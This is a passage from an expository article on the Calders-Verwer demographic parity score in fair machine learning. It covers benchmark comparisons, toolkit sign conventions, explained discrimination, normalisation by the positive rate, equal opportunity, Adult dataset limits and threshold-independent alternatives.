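Calders and Verwer's names returned in a large comparison of methods. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, credit them with a measure called "CV", but define it as

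CV = 1 − [P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S≠1)]

Here Ŷ is the predicted outcome. With this formula, perfect parity is 1, and the score for the ten applicants is 0.60 instead of 0.40. Feldman and colleagues, three of whom worked on the benchmark, had called this form Zemel fairness. Friedler and colleagues wanted all their fairness measures to equal 1 at perfect fairness, and left out the absolute value so that the result would show which group was ahead. A reader who mistakes their "CV" for the original score will interpret a perfectly equal classifier as a maximally unequal one.

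The benchmark covered CV2NB, the prejudice remover, Feldman and colleagues' repair and Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit. It also included four ordinary classifiers: a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression. CV2NB and the prejudice remover ran on code that Kamishima had released. The data came from five sources.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attributes |
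|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Firefighter's promotion | Race |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| ProPublica | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | Race, sex |
| ProPublica, violent crime | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | Race, sex |

Earlier papers often prepared the same data in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Friedler and colleagues gave every method the same prepared data and the same ten random splits, with two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing. They also searched over each method's settings, trying values of η up to 300. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset.

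They found that the fairness measures fell into two main sets. The CV measure correlated closely with the selection-rate ratio, and measures that compare error rates between groups correlated closely with one another. Overall accuracy correlated with the error-rate measures, so they concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness mainly concerns the CV measure and the ratio. They recommended reporting error rates by group together with either the CV measure or the ratio.

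The evidence for treating the difference and the ratio as interchangeable is weak. The correlations come from only two dataset-algorithm pairs and are shown in charts, with no coefficients in the text. A difference and a ratio of the same two rates will also move together as long as the overall share of positives stays about the same. When that share changes, one measure can change without the other. For example, rates of 0.80 and 0.40 have the same difference as rates of 0.45 and 0.05, but the ratio is 0.50 for the first pair and about 0.11 for the second.

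Friedler and colleagues' other main finding was that results varied a great deal between random splits of the same data. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Zafar and colleagues' method offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its selection-rate ratio had a large standard deviation over the ten splits. Friedler and colleagues concluded that testing on a single split is not enough.

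Some of this variation is sampling error, and how much depends on the dataset. A third of the Ricci data is about 39 people. If half are white and half of each group gets promoted, chance alone gives the CV score a standard error of about 0.16. A third of Adult is about 10,000 people, and with the recorded rates of high income the standard error is only about 0.008, so larger swings must come mostly from the learning algorithm. In response, Huang and Vishnoi's *Stable and Fair Classification* (2019) added a penalty for instability to several fair classifiers and proved a limit on how much the result can change when the training data change slightly.

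### Names and signs in software

Toolkits brought the measure to people who had not read any of these papers. PyPI's *Fairness-aware machine learning* page offers the benchmark's code as a Python package called "fairness", which is unrelated to the R package of the same name. The prejudice remover in IBM's AIF360 runs code from Kamishima's early research, as modified for the benchmark. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022), a study of the effects of combining several fairness methods, used AIF360 because it had one of the largest collections of methods, measures and datasets.

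The toolkits differ in the name, the sign and even the type of measure. The third column gives the result for the ten applicants, with men as the favoured group.

| Tool | Name of the measure | Ten applicants | More than two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| themis-ml | Mean difference: favoured minus protected | 0.40 | Not covered |
| AIF360 | Statistical parity difference, or mean difference: protected minus favoured | −0.40 | The user sorts the groups into two pools |
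| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference: highest rate minus lowest | 0.40 | The same formula applies |
| Holistic AI | Statistical parity: first group minus second | 0.40 or −0.40, depending on the order | A separate function |
| R package "fairness" | Proportional parity: each group's rate divided by a reference group's | 0.5 | Each group is compared with the reference group |

"Mean difference" therefore has opposite signs in themis-ml and AIF360. The R package's use of "demographic parity" is also misleading, because its metric compares the number of positive predictions in each group without accounting for group size.

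themis-ml also reports a confidence interval, which is useful for small samples. For the ten applicants, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.95, so a gap of 0.40 among so few people could easily be chance.

With three groups, the choice of tool can matter more than the sign of the score. Suppose a company accepts 50% of a favoured group, 30% of a second group with 80 applicants and 60% of a third with 20. Pooling the second and third groups, as an AIF360 user might, gives a combined rate of 36% and an absolute gap of 0.14. Averaging the two groups' gaps from the favoured group, one of the options in the 2018 benchmark, gives 0.05. Reporting the largest of those gaps, as Žliobaitė advises, gives 0.20. Fairlearn gives 0.30 because it compares the highest rate, here the third group's, with the lowest.

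### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the difference to judge and train classifiers. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses the measured violation of demographic parity as an index of unfairness. It also states the 80% rule in both directions, so neither group's rate may fall below 0.8 times the other's, whereas Feldman and colleagues' version protects only one group. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) cites Microsoft's May 2020 report on Fairlearn.

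The old name still appears occasionally. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) mentions the "Calders-Verwer (CV) score" as a measure related to statistical parity and cites a study that used statistical parity to examine the overrepresentation of minorities in the Dutch criminal justice system.

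## Weaknesses found in the score and the corrections proposed, 2011–2026

### Differences with a legitimate explanation

The CV score counts every difference in acceptance rates as discrimination, even one with an acceptable cause. In 2011 Calders himself, with Indrė Žliobaitė and Faisal Kamiran, proposed splitting the gap into a part that a legitimate factor explains and a remainder. The journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), gives the example of a job that many highly educated men but few highly educated women apply for. Selecting on education then favours men, which they consider neither undesirable nor illegal.

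Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to two university programmes, and each programme accepts men and women at the same rate.

| Programme | Men applying | Women applying | Acceptance rate | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 | 20 | 60% | 48 | 12 |
| Medicine | 20 | 80 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | | 52 | 28 |

The CV score is 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24, although neither programme prefers men. For each programme *k*, write aₖ and bₖ for the acceptance rates of men and women, and mₖ and fₖ for the shares of all men and all women who apply there. Then

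explained part = Σ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(mₖ − fₖ)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, the whole score. Subtracting the explained part from the score always leaves

unexplained part = Σ ½(mₖ + fₖ)(aₖ − bₖ)

which is an average of the gaps inside the programmes, and here it is zero. If engineering had instead admitted 52 men and 8 women, its rates would have been 65% and 40% and the score 0.32, of which 0.195 is explained and 0.125 is not.

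Kamiran and his co-authors warned that methods that remove the whole gap "start reverse discriminating". In the example, the only way to bring the score to zero without moving places between programmes is for engineering to accept all 20 women who apply and for medicine to refuse all 20 men.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the best-known real case. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts that a 1975 study traced women's lower overall admission rate to their applying to more competitive departments. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), which compares EU non-discrimination law with statistical measures, applies what it calls "conditional demographic parity" to part of the Berkeley data. The gap appears in the university-wide figures but disappears when applicants are compared within departments.

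With the correction, the dispute becomes which factors may explain a gap. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* allows a factor to do so only if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory", and no calculation can settle what to accept. If schools had steered girls away from engineering, the formula would still class the 0.24 as explained. A lender could also use neighbourhood to "explain" a racial gap in loans, which is redlining.

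### Dependence on the overall positive rate

The CV score shrinks when a classifier gives very few people the positive label, as naive Bayes did on the Adult dataset. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015), Žliobaitė proposed dividing the score by the largest value it could have at the same overall positive rate.

Let *p* be that rate and *q* the favoured group's share of the population. The gap is widest when everyone in the favoured group is ahead of everyone in the protected group in the queue. Žliobaitė compares this to an evacuation of the Titanic in which all of first class boards the lifeboats before anyone from third class.

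- If *p* is at most *q*, the places run out within the favoured group. Its acceptance rate is *p*/*q*, the protected group's is 0, and the gap is *p*/*q*.
- If *p* is larger than *q*, the whole favoured group gets in and the protected group gets the places left over. Its acceptance rate is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), so the gap is 1 − (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

The smaller of the two expressions is always the one that applies, so

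largest possible score = min(*p*/*q*, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Žliobaitė trained classifiers on half of the Adult dataset and tested them on the other half. The results show how much the division changes. "Massaging" is Kamiran and Calders's method of altering training labels.

| Labels | Share "high" | CV score | Share of largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the data | 24.7% | 0.199 | 54% |
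| Logistic regression with sex | 20.2% | 0.183 | 61% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 20.1% | 0.176 | 60% |
| Logistic regression after massaging | 22.1% | 0.069 | 21% |
| Naive Bayes with sex | 15.4% | 0.135 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 14.4% | 0.109 | 51% |
| Naive Bayes after massaging | 15.4% | 0.068 | 30% |

The naive Bayes classifier that uses sex has a raw discrimination score about a third lower than the data's, but its score is higher than the data's when each is measured as a share of its maximum possible value.

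The same arithmetic shows that the relative gap grew in the 2018 experiment by Kamishima and colleagues, even though the original prejudice remover cut the CV score on Adult from logistic regression's 0.172 to 0.056. The percentages below are calculated from their published figures and assume that two thirds of the people are men. Logistic regression labelled 18.5% of people "high", so its score could not have exceeded 0.185 ÷ 0.667 = 0.28, and it reached 62% of that maximum. The prejudice remover labelled only 5.0% "high", which lowered the maximum to 0.075, and its score reached 75% of that. The selection-rate ratio also showed a wider relative gap, falling from about 0.29 to about 0.18.

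Accuracy has a similar problem, since a classifier that rarely predicts "high" can score well on data where most people are "low". Žliobaitė therefore recommends Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier improves on random guessing at the same positive rate. She considers the raw figures adequate when the positive rate is fixed, as it often is in practice, for example when a university has a set number of places. When the rate can vary, the raw score is still useful because it gives the difference in people's actual chances, and a gap of 0.056 affects fewer people than one of 0.172.

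### Equal opportunity and trust in the labels

In Žliobaitė's table, the recorded incomes in the Adult data set have a score of 0.199. A classifier that predicted every income correctly would have the same score and would fail demographic parity. By her formula, to satisfy parity it would have to lose accuracy equal to the score times the smaller group's share of the population. On Adult that is about 6.5 percentage points, the result of labelling a fifth of all women "high" although their recorded incomes are low.

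Hardt and colleagues objected mainly that when groups differ in how often they repay loans, demographic parity forbids the perfect predictor of repayment, which in their view "can hardly be considered discriminatory". They proposed "equal opportunity" instead, which requires each group to have the same true positive rate, the chance of a positive decision among people whose true outcome is positive. A stricter version, "equalized odds", also requires equal false positive rates, the chance of a positive decision among people whose true outcome is negative.

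If both groups have true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, and their base rates (the shares whose true outcome is positive) are *r*₁ and *r*₀, then

CV score = (*t* − *f*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

If base rates differ between groups, a classifier can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if its true positive rate *t* equals its false positive rate *f*, in which case its decisions carry no information about the outcome. A classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but only if the group with the lower base rate has a higher false positive rate.

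Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They imagined a lender that profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white people to get a loan under the single threshold, while demographic parity reversed this. The profit figures are only illustrative, because "default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan.

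Equal opportunity depends on the recorded outcomes being right. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are creditworthy, but a bank's biased staff recorded only 20 of those women as creditworthy. A classifier that copies the records has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Its CV score is 0.20, which is the gap the staff's bias created. According to Kamishima and colleagues, requiring decisions to be independent of the sensitive attribute implies that the training labels may be unfair or unreliable, whereas the condition of Hardt and colleagues assumes that they are fair. Hardt and colleagues concede that the measurement of the outcome may be biased. The better measure therefore depends on where the labels came from, since loan repayment is easier to trust than a manager's past hiring decisions.

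The same reply applies to the loss of accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024), which Calders co-wrote, argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false because researchers measure both against data they assume to be biased.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to both their own measure and the CV score. They constructed two cases in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution. In the first, the most accurate credit score uses a marker of group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the second, it uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment and also differs between groups. Any test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores must give the same result for both cases, although many people would call the first profiling and the second legitimate. Telling them apart requires knowing what the features mean, as does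 deciding which differences between groups count as explained.

### One income line and one dataset

Much of the evidence about the score comes from the Adult dataset. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) examined how far results from Adult can be generalised. They counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset; the earliest they knew of was the 2009 workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy. They traced Adult to a 1994 census survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 records, that included actual incomes, so they could vary the $50,000 income threshold.

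The $50,000 threshold is high. In 1994, the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for everyone, the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore label every woman "low" and be right about most of them. Logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% overall, whereas models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000, training a new classifier each time. The parity gap changed substantially, and closing it reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. *FETA* (2022), a study of fairness in neural networks, set its own threshold at $30,000, citing these experiments as evidence that unfairness was most severe around that level. Conclusions about which method achieves a low CV score with the least loss of accuracy may therefore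 hold only for the original threshold.

They also built new datasets from a much larger census survey, including one on the incomes of 1.66 million people in 2018. Across the United States, an ordinary classifier gave white people the positive label 17.7 percentage points more often than black people. Using separate thresholds for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points but lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which had removed most of the gap in their own tests, left a gap of 16.6 points and lowered accuracy to 78.7%.

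Results also varied by state. Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A classifier that met parity in one state could violate it in another. Results varied much less over time. Classifiers trained on 2014 data were slightly less accurate by 2018, but their parity gaps hardly changed.

### One decision threshold

The score can also change with the classifier's threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), where ΔDP is the demographic parity difference, gives an example with four people. Two from one group have predicted probabilities of 0.35 and 0.55, and two from the other have 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group gets the positive label and the gap is zero. At 0.6, only the person with 0.65 does, and the gap is 0.5. A college that changes its threshold to admit a different number of students each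 year could satisfy parity one year and violate it the next without changing its model.

Han and colleagues keep demographic parity as the goal but compare the groups' whole distributions of predicted probabilities. One of their two measures, ABCC, is the area between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. The vertical distance between the curves at any threshold is the absolute gap in positive rates, so ABCC is the average gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the four people, the gap is 0.5 between 0.35 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.65, and zero elsewhere, so ABCC is 0.10. The other measure, ABPC, is the area between the two density curves. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the distance that Dwork and colleagues used to define statistical parity, applied to predicted probabilities instead of outcomes.

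They tested three neural networks: an ordinary one, one with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average probabilities, and one trained against an adversary that is trained to infer the sensitive attribute from the network's prediction. The results for predicting employment, with sex as the sensitive attribute, are averages over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy | Gap at one threshold | ABCC | ABPC |
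|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.42 |
| With penalty | 81.6% | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| With adversary | 77.7% | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The distributions differ far more under the penalty, although the two corrected networks are about equal by the usual gap, and by that measure the penalty appears to have almost no drawback. On the Adult dataset, the penalty failed even by the usual measure. It cut the gap between men and women in average probabilities from 0.259 to 0.013, but the gap in decisions only from 0.218 to 0.156. Kamishima and colleagues had found much the same with their own penalty.

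Whether the new measures are better depends on the use. Han and colleagues accept that a zero gap at a given threshold makes the decisions at that threshold independent of the sensitive attribute. If a bank will use only one threshold, the CV score at that threshold describes its decisions, while ABCC averages in many thresholds that the bank will never use. ABCC also depends on the scale of the probabilities. Halving all four probabilities in the example would halve ABCC to 0.05 without changing anyone's rank. ABPC avoids this, but computing it requires an estimate of each group's density curve.

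### Calders's later work on group measures

In his 2024 papers, Calders questioned training classifiers to meet a group target, a practice his own work had helped to establish. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) compared several correction methods on the Adult dataset and found that the share of people labelled "high" ranged from 0.5% to 39.3% across methods, against 23.9% in the data. Because two thirds of the people are men, a classifier that labels 0.5% "high" cannot have a CV score above 0.0075, however it ranks them. A method can also improve its fairness figures while selecting fewer people from the protected group.

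Goethals and colleagues are also concerned that correction methods change the order of people within each group, so that one woman overtakes another for no evident reason. To illustrate when this is justified, they use a model trained on biased incomes that gives every woman 90% of the score of a man with the same education. The women are in the right order among themselves, so lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 removes the bias completely. Goethals and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are enough exactly when the biased scores rank people correctly within each group. Reordering makes sense only if there is also bias within a group, for instance if employers had penalised mothers but not other women.

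This partly vindicates the separate thresholds used in Calders and Verwer's simplest method, which had performed worse than CV2NB. Favier and Calders (2024) likewise conclude in *Cherry on the Cake* that some of the earliest methods are theoretically optimal if the underlying classifier estimates probabilities well.

Favier and Calders study "cherry-picking", which means passing over better candidates for worse ones from the same group in order to satisfy a fairness measure. Dwork and colleagues had objected earlier that statistical parity permits this, since it fixes only how many people from each group to accept. Favier and Calders ask whether a classifier might cherry-pick without anyone intending it, because doing so is the best solution to the optimisation problem.

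Some fairness measures can be met by selecting people who are certain to fail. Suppose a college must equalise precision, the share of admitted students who go on to succeed. It admits 100 men, 60 of whom succeed, and 40 women, 36 of whom succeed, so precision is 60% for men and 90% for women. The college could bring the women's figure down to 60% by admitting 120 more women with an even chance of success, or by admitting just 20 more who are certain to drop out. A college that wants to change as little as possible will choose the second option.

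Demographic parity does not create this incentive. The college would need to admit a certain number of additional women to close the gap, and choosing the best candidates would not worsen its CV score. Favier and Calders show that separate thresholds can be optimal under demographic parity, so the harsher result applies to other measures. The score still cannot be used to detect cherry-picking, because it is the same whichever women the college admits. Favier and Calders call it "disingenuous and potentially dangerous" to discuss fairness purely as an optimisation problem.

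Some researchers now add a test on individuals. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) reports group measures together with a "flip rate", which is how often the prediction changes when a person's sensitive attribute is switched in the test data. The flip rate detects direct use of the attribute but not redlining, because a classifier that never receives the attribute has a flip rate of zero no matter how unequal its decisions are.
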